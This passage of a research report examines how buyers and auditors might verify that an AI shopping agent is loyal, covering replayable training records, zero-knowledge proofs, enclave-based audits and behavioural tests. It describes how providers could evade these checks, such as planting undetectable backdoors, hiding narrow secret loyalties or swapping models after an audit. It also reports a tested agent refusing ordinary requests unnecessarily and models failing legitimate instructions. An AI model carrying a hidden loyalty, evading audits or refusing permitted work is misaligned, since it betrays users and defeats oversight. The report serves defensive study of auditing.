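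This seems practical for a shopping company that fine-tunes a small open model on one rented server. It is much harder for a large run, where thousands of GPUs exchange results at every step, because every GPU and every link between them needs protection. The provider may also have physical access to those machines for months, and the known attacks on memory encryption need only brief access.

### Transcripts that a verifier partly re-runs

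A verifier who distrusts the hardware can repeat part of the training. The provider saves checkpoints of the weights at intervals and commits to them. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next few training steps with the recorded data and compares the result with the provider's.

Jia and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. According to *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the Proof-of-Learning verifier prioritizes the steps that changed the weights most. A provider who knows this can keep its disloyal updates small.

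Rounding can make re-run training produce slightly different weights, as it can with a model's re-run answers, so the verifier has to accept any weights that are close enough. *OVIG* (2026) points out that many such checks reduce a whole stretch of training to a single distance, and a harmful change can be as small as a rounding difference. *PoTS* (2025) also finds re-run checks ineffective against the small weight changes made by backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on.

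Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) took a statistical approach. Just after training on a piece of data, a model temporarily predicts it unusually well, so a verifier can check the checkpoints for this effect to test whether the provider used the declared data in the declared order. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that this pattern can persist when the provider adds undeclared data, and in their tests the method did not reliably detect such additions. The method is therefore better evidence that the provider used the declared data than that it used nothing else.

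More recent work removes the rounding differences. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any pre-training step and get the same bits, even on a different make of processor. Their software fixes the order of every sum and computes each random number from a seed and a position. Gensyn, the company behind the model, also published all the pre-training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs and cost about five times as much as it would have with ordinary optimised software.

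The reported speed and batch size imply that the run had roughly 86,000 steps. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check one step each. Volunteers choosing steps at random would need about a million checks on average to cover them all, so someone should assign the steps. The replay software also relies on a library that Gensyn describes as proprietary, and a cautious auditor would want an independent version.

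Liu and Sharma reduce the work of verification by checking only a random 1% of steps during training. At every step, their software records hashes of the data and the optimiser's state. It also multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed smaller matrix and hashes the result, which makes it hard to swap the weights between steps unnoticed. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%.

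As with sampled proofs of inference, checking 1% of training steps has a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsified 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one that falsified a single step. One batch in Gensyn's run held 1,152 passages of about 4,100 tokens each, so 250 short poisoned documents could fit into one step. A model might not learn a lasting preference from one step, however. If the provider needed 50 steps, the check would have a 39% chance of catching it.

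The program that makes these checks runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge or alter it. This assumption may be reasonable for their main purpose, making academic results easier to trust, but it is a lot to assume about a company that owns the machine and earns money from a sponsor.

In Xia and colleagues' scheme, a separate auditor repeats some steps of a fine-tuning run. The provider seals its records of the run before anyone draws the random numbers used to choose those steps. The auditor samples more heavily from steps with unusual losses or large updates. In two tests with altered learning rates, this cut the audit time by 49% and 67%. When the provider had skipped updates instead, the unusual group contained almost none of the false steps, and the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. The steps in fine-tuning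 on favourable reviews would presumably look ordinary too, so an auditor worried about a sponsor's influence should probably sample uniformly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of a training step takes more computation than a proof of inference because it must also cover calculating how each weight should change (the backward pass) and updating the weights.

The largest model in a published proof of this kind appears to have 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the proof, which covers one step of LoRA fine-tuning on one example, with the original weights frozen. The proof took 249 seconds, the commitments took another 554, and checking took under four. If every step took the same time, proving fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, one at a time, would take more than nine days on one A100 GPU.

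Proofs of training that updates every weight have covered only models with up to tens of millions of parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a system called Kaizen as taking 882 seconds to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. According to Liu and Sharma, another system, zkDL, takes under a second per step at that size, but Kaizen also combines the proofs of successive steps into one short proof.

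Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the provider commit to its finished weights and then prove how well the model predicts text that the auditor chooses. Adding up timings of separate operations, they estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. An auditor could choose a sponsor's advertising copy, and a suspiciously good prediction would suggest that the provider had trained the model on it, though a poor prediction wouldn't rule that out.

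A proof can also show that a trainer followed a rule about data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the trainer uses an example that the agreed policy doesn't allow, or skips or reorders an update. A valid proof therefore shows that the fine-tuning run used no disallowed examples, but someone still has to decide which examples the policy should allow.

### The argument that large runs are provable

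In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge proofs of training are expensive because of how existing systems work, not because the task requires it. They cite an earlier estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, and say their own design would add 2% to 10% to the cost.

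Before training, the provider commits to a full description of the procedure, the data and the starting weights. During the run, its GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device owned by the auditor also records hashes of the traffic between servers. Without that device, the provider could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.

Once the records are fixed, the auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The provider repeats the step and proves in zero knowledge that those entries are correct. Most of the saving comes from sampling. If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, 4,605 random checks would miss them all about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

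Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate $2 million to $10 million in extra training costs for a $100 million run of a 405-billion-parameter model. A realistic set of challenges would cost about $326,000. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

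The paper's only measurement is the overhead of making training repeatable, which was 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Its other figures are estimates. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the arithmetic GPUs use, even for a language model with a million parameters. According to the paper, producing one is the riskiest milestone, and failure would require a new protocol. The title therefore overstates what has been done, and the paper is better read as a detailed research plan.

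The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, training runs spread over several sites, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the better attempts. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train agents, so a preference for a sponsor could easily arise during that training.

Small amounts of hidden data are another gap. If the provider trains on *α* times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks of the inputs detect this with probability:

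*1 − α^(−Q)*

Seven checks will catch a doubling of the training data 99% of the time. By the same formula, catching 250 documents added to 15 million at that rate would take about 276,000 checks. The paper mainly covers limits on computing power, which a company can't evade without a lot of extra training, whereas training a model to favor someone other than its user may take very little.

| Work | What it covered | Largest model | Reported cost |
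|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Pre-training that anyone can replay | 1.61 billion parameters | About 5 times ordinary training |
| Liu and Sharma | Training with 1% of steps re-run | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time |
| Xia and colleagues | A sampled audit of fine-tuning | 7 billion | Depends on the sample |
| Liao and colleagues | Proof of one fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 803 seconds, including commitments |
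| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Design for sampled proofs of pre-training | 405 billion, not built | 2% to 10%, mostly estimated |

### Secret data and outside auditors

Gensyn could publish everything because it wanted an open model. Most providers treat their data and methods as trade secrets, and some train on customers' conversations, which they can't publish without exposing personal data. These providers could show an auditor what they can't show users. In the scheme that Xia and colleagues tested, the auditor receives the checkpoints and batches. The auditor could then sign a verdict tied to the hash of the final weights, and a buyer's phone could compare that hash with the one the service attests. The buyer would have to trust the auditor, and the scheme explicitly doesn't cover an auditor who colludes with the provider.

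Cryptography can limit how much of the training data an auditor sees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the provider first proves that its committed data produced its committed weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data. For example, an auditor might ask how many documents mention pair B's brand and how many of those come from the brand's own website. But an auditor who can't read the data may not think to ask about something like a folder of paid reviews, which someone browsing the files might happen to notice.

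Answering an auditor's questions can leak personal data too. An auditor allowed unlimited queries could ask whether the data contain a particular person's name and medical condition. The provider could limit auditors to totals over many documents, but totals would make a few planted documents harder to find. If a customer has a conversation erased after training, nobody can repeat the training steps that used it, so the auditor would have to check those steps before the deletion.

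### What a perfect lineage leaves open

Even a flawless record of every document and every line of code wouldn't show the buyer what the model had learned. Gensyn's model trained on roughly 400 billion tokens, which would take one person about 2,300 years to read without a break. The data might contain more praise for pair B simply because more people bought it. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases from a model, and Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that the provider openly committed to.

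Inspecting the finished weights may not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two relevant results under standard cryptographic assumptions. One is that a provider can plant a backdoor in any model so that no efficient tester limited to querying the model can find an input on which it differs from the original. Someone with the secret key can produce such inputs easily.

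The other result covers auditors who have the complete model. Even if the provider must use an agreed algorithm and agreed data, it can plant a backdoor by controlling only the random numbers used in training. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even when it also receives those random numbers. An auditor could therefore confirm the data and code, inspect every weight and still miss the backdoor.

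This second result applies to a few specific learning methods, mainly random Fourier features, which is much simpler than a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that limit and extends the idea to neural networks and language models that the provider has deliberately scrambled. Neither paper shows that every backdoor is undetectable, and a careless provider might leave one that an inspector could find.

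The theorem strengthens the case for lineage, because a training record can rule out some backdoors that inspection can't find. If an outside party supplies the random seed after the provider has committed to its data and code, the provider can't choose the random numbers. Committing to the starting weights isn't enough, since the provider may have chosen them to create a backdoor. A full replay of training should also expose any scrambling of the weights that isn't in the declared code. But neither measure would stop a provider from hiding a trigger among millions of openly declared documents.

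## Testing whether the attested agent is loyal

The agent may still favour pair B even if every check passes, meaning that the weights match a public commitment, the prompt is neutral, the log is complete and the training record lists every document. These checks cover what the files are and where they came from, but not how the agent treats a buyer.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that testing an agent by trying to provoke bad behaviour covers only threats the testers know about, and can't confirm which model a service runs. A provider could therefore give the auditor a fair model and serve buyers a different one.

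An auditor can prevent that swap by testing a committed model and publishing the score beside the commitment. The buyer's phone then checks that the model answering its request matches the commitment. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) demonstrated this with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider proves each answer on a test set, and every proof contains a hash of the model's weights. A user who later doubts an answer can demand a proof for it and compare the hashes. At the time, a proof for one token from a language model with just 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes.

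### An audit inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses hardware instead. The provider encrypts its weights, the auditor encrypts its test program and questions, and each sends its encrypted files to a TEE whose software both have checked. The TEE runs the test, releases a single overall score, and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, program and questions. This statement goes into a transparency log.

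When a user connects, the serving TEE fetches the statement, hashes the weights that the provider loads, and stops if they don't match. With each reply it signs

*h(W) ‖ x ‖ y ‖ R*

Here *h(W)* is the hash of the weights, *x* the prompt, *y* the reply and *R* the audit score. The provider never sees the auditor's questions, so it can't train the model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

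An optional first step lets the provider compress the model for the audit and then serve the full version. The TEE certifies that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the paper's tests, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark and the full model 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in context size. Compression could also change a slight brand preference, so the auditor should test the exact version that buyers will use.

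The prototype ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's enclaves without a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the full model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but by their own prices that figure is for an ordinary processor without the enclave, and the figure with the enclave is about 48 times. An audit of 1,000 purchases at 10,000 tokens each would cost an affordable $580 but keep one machine busy for about two months.

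Newer hardware largely removes this problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that well-configured systems lost 1% to 3% of their speed, including one running a 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Poorly configured systems lost 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in a low figure, and they tested speed rather than security. This is still the best evidence so far that a TEE can run a large model with little loss of speed, at least within one server.

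### Proving the score

Zero-knowledge evaluation has also become faster. With the method of Liang and colleagues, which proves how well a committed model predicts an auditor's text, a provider can also prove the difference between its model's errors on two sets of passages:

*v = L(W, S₀) − L(W, S₁)*

*L* is the prediction error, which is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. If *S₀* recommends pair A and *S₁* is the same text with the brand names switched, a large positive *v* means that the model assigns a higher probability to praise for pair B. That would be a reason to investigate, though the model's training data may just have contained more good reviews of pair B.

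For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving a 512-token passage would take an estimated 131 seconds, so a thousand passages would take about a day and a half. The provider has to do this only once per version. As with FlashProve, the proof covers a whole-number copy of the weights.

Prediction error is also an indirect measure of how an agent makes purchases. FlashProve could test choices more directly. It proves one token by default, which is enough if an auditor writes questions that the model answers with "A" or "B". At its reported batch speed, proving the answers to a thousand such questions would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU, if each question fits into 1,024 tokens.

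### What the certificate has to cover

One sentence in the system prompt can change which flights a model recommends, so testing the weights alone reveals little about a shopping agent. The auditor should therefore test the weights, prompt and harness together and sign a hash of all three. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a confidential service on Microsoft's Azure cloud already does part of this by publishing a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.

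Most buyers couldn't use such a certificate today. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported in September that none of the four large vendors it examined offered attested inference through an API. OpenAI has since started its pilot, but only for a small group of customers.

A provider could also repeat the audit until its agent passes. If a biased agent has a 5% chance of passing, a provider that submits 20 slightly different versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one certificate. The log should therefore record every audit when it begins, so that readers can count the failures and the audits that never finished.

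### The Loyal Agents evaluator

An auditor still needs a way to test loyalty. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) built one for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative. Greenwood found that the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI include no duty of loyalty, and so wrote a model contract that includes one. The contract requires the agent to act on authorised requests, put the user's interests first, take care, stay within its authority and disclose conflicts. It also gives buyers a chance to confirm or correct an order, a rule taken from American law on electronic transactions.

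The test has 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, with the contract's duties and the user's spending limits in its prompt. Seven rule-based scorers check specific duties, and a second OpenAI model judges whether the whole response matches a description of what a loyal agent would do. The main results were:

| Check | Scenarios where it applied | Passed |
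|---|---|---|
| Offered a chance to confirm or correct | 47 | 47 |
| Kept payments from sellers out of the decision | 3 | 3 |
| Respected a website's machine-readable terms | 4 | 4 |
| Put the law before company policy | 3 | 3 |
| Dealt fairly with another party's loyal agent | 1 | 1 |
| Model judge, consumer scenarios | 40 | 33 |
| Model judge, business scenarios | 7 | 7 |

All seven failures were unnecessary refusals. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the agent replied that it was only authorised to make purchases from certain vendors. The contract's warnings seem to have made the agent too cautious to be useful.

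The check that matters most to the headphones buyer applied in only three scenarios. The agent passed all three, but even if these were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level. One of the passes was also doubtful. The agent was expected to disclose any affiliate links, but it recommended televisions without mentioning any, and the judge gave it a score of only 0.50.

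Greenwood acknowledges that its scenarios are hand-picked, that nobody has measured how much the judge's scores vary between random seeds, and that a model judging another model may share its blind spots. The evaluator also doesn't cover long conversations or attempts to manipulate the agent, and Greenwood doesn't offer the results as a certificate of loyalty. The results show that a model told to be loyal mostly follows clear rules, but not whether a model has a preference that the prompt doesn't mention.

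### Refusals and model judges

A loyalty test has to penalise refusals, or an agent could pass by doing nothing. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training loyal agents, describes loyalty as "constrained helpfulness, not refusal". *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 75 tasks in which an agent represents one person while talking to another. For example, the agent might represent a seller while talking to a buyer who wants to know the lowest price the seller would accept. The agent can fail by revealing the price, giving in to pressure or hinting that the seller is desperate, but also by refusing the seller's own reasonable requests.

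Nine of the 13 models tested failed in at most about 20% of cases, and three failed in more than half. On the main set of tasks, those three leaked secrets in only 3% of cases, compared with 12% for the nine, but failed to follow legitimate instructions in 67%. Counting only leaks would therefore have ranked the three worst models first. However, none of the six failure types tested involves an agent that favours its own provider.

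Model judges are a weak way to find that kind of favouritism. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested ten models on detecting hidden intentions in chatbot replies, including covert product promotion. Without being told which kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-4.1 caught 80% of the manipulative replies but also flagged 19% of the innocent ones. If 1% of an agent's replies were manipulative, only about 4% of the replies GPT-4.1 flagged would be manipulative. Newer judges may do better, but they would need a very low false-alarm rate to be useful when manipulation is rare.

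An auditor can count purchases without a judge. It could offer the agent two pairs of headphones with the same price and features, switch the brand names and positions at random, and record which brand the agent orders. A neutral agent would pick each brand half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an agent that picks brand B 55% of the time, the auditor needs about 780 purchases. For 51%, it needs about 19,600.

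Such a test would be much stronger evidence about a sponsor than three scenarios with a known commission. But a brand's reputation can be a legitimate reason to prefer it, so the result would show that the agent prefers a brand, but not why.

### Secret loyalties

In the worst case, the provider or someone inside it trains a preference into the model and hides it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that researchers have neglected this danger. It focuses mainly on loyalty to governments, company executives and other powerful actors, rather than to brands. The paper distinguishes secret loyalties by when they become active and how the model acts on them. A loyalty may become active only in narrow circumstances or whenever the model sees an opportunity, and the model may take one fixed action or choose for itself how to help.

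*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) provides some evidence for the threat. It reports that black-box audits missed narrow secret loyalties in small open models.

Kwon and colleagues say the threat can be addressed because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. An auditor can list likely beneficiaries and compare how the model treats each of them with how it treats similar people or companies, whereas an auditor looking for misaligned goals in general may not know what to look for. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that the list of plausible beneficiaries is short, and that models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, so auditors can use one company's model to check another's.

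This argument works well for heads of state and AI executives but less well for shopping, where any of thousands of brands might be the sponsor. Testing 1,000 brands with 780 purchases each would take 780,000 purchases, and at the 5% significance level, about 50 brands would appear to have an effect by chance. An auditor could shorten the list if providers and deployers had to disclose their commercial partners, but the list would omit any partner they didn't disclose.

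*A research agenda for secret loyalties* reviews four defences: monitoring the training data, testing behaviour, examining the model's internals and monitoring the model in use. Each has gaps. Harmful training data can look innocent, a model may recognise that it is being tested, and an attacker with access to training could also corrupt the monitor. The agenda proposes to build test models with known loyalties, measure how well existing defences work on them, study which attacks are feasible, protect the monitors, and look for ways to find and remove a loyalty after training. The programme is sensible, but most of it is about finding out whether the defences work, so it is not yet known whether the problem is "addressable".

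Some of its recommendations can be followed before that research is done. Developers could restrict access to the training process, even for executives, and governments could buy models from several vendors and get their testing tools from a different supplier. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also recommend tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats, and want intelligence agencies to test developers' security by trying to break in.

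### What weights and outside auditors could add

An auditor with the weights can look for a hidden loyalty without guessing the request that activates it. The auditor could use interpretability methods, which study a model's internal computations, to check whether the model treats one company, but not similar ones, as a reason to act. The research agenda warns that such a loyalty may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the company, and that a narrow loyalty may leave fewer traces. The undetectable-backdoor theorem suggests that some hidden behaviour could escape any inspection. Failing to find a hidden loyalty would therefore be only modest evidence that the agent is loyal to its user, though finding one would be strong evidence of a problem.

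Providers are reluctant to hand over their weights, but an audit might not require it. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the audit program runs beside the weights and releases only a score, so it could presumably include interpretability tools as well as questions. As with audits of hidden training data, though, the auditor could easily miss something it hadn't thought to check for.

An auditor's independence matters at least as much as its access. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of introducing secret loyalties, and such leaders could also influence an internal audit. An outside auditor can publish a bad result if it can survive losing the provider as a customer. The buyer's phone could require certificates from two auditors that the provider didn't choose. This would make the audits harder to corrupt, though both auditors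 might still miss the same problem.

### Accidental and deliberate preferences

A model can also favour someone without anyone planning it, as xAI says happened when Grok consulted Elon Musk's views. A shopping agent could come to prefer the pair B headphones if its training rewarded purchases that buyers didn't return, and buyers happened to return pair B less often.

Evidence about training helps much more with deliberate preferences. Someone who installs one has to change the data, the training objective or the weights, so a complete and truthful record must contain some trace of the change. To hide it, they would have to disguise the change or falsify the record, and either is riskier if outsiders can replay the training. In the small-model study, data monitoring identified the examples responsible, although less precisely when they were rarer.

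If a preference is accidental, the record may be complete and accurate yet contain nothing suspicious. An auditor could read the reward for unreturned purchases and reasonably approve it. Behavioural tests are more useful here because nobody has designed the preference to evade them. The purchase test with switched brands might well find an accidental preference for pair B but miss a deliberate one that activates only for certain buyers.

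If a provider learns from an audit that its agent has an accidental preference, and keeps serving the same weights without telling buyers, it can no longer call the preference a mere accident. A public log would show the date of the audit and how long those weights stayed in service.
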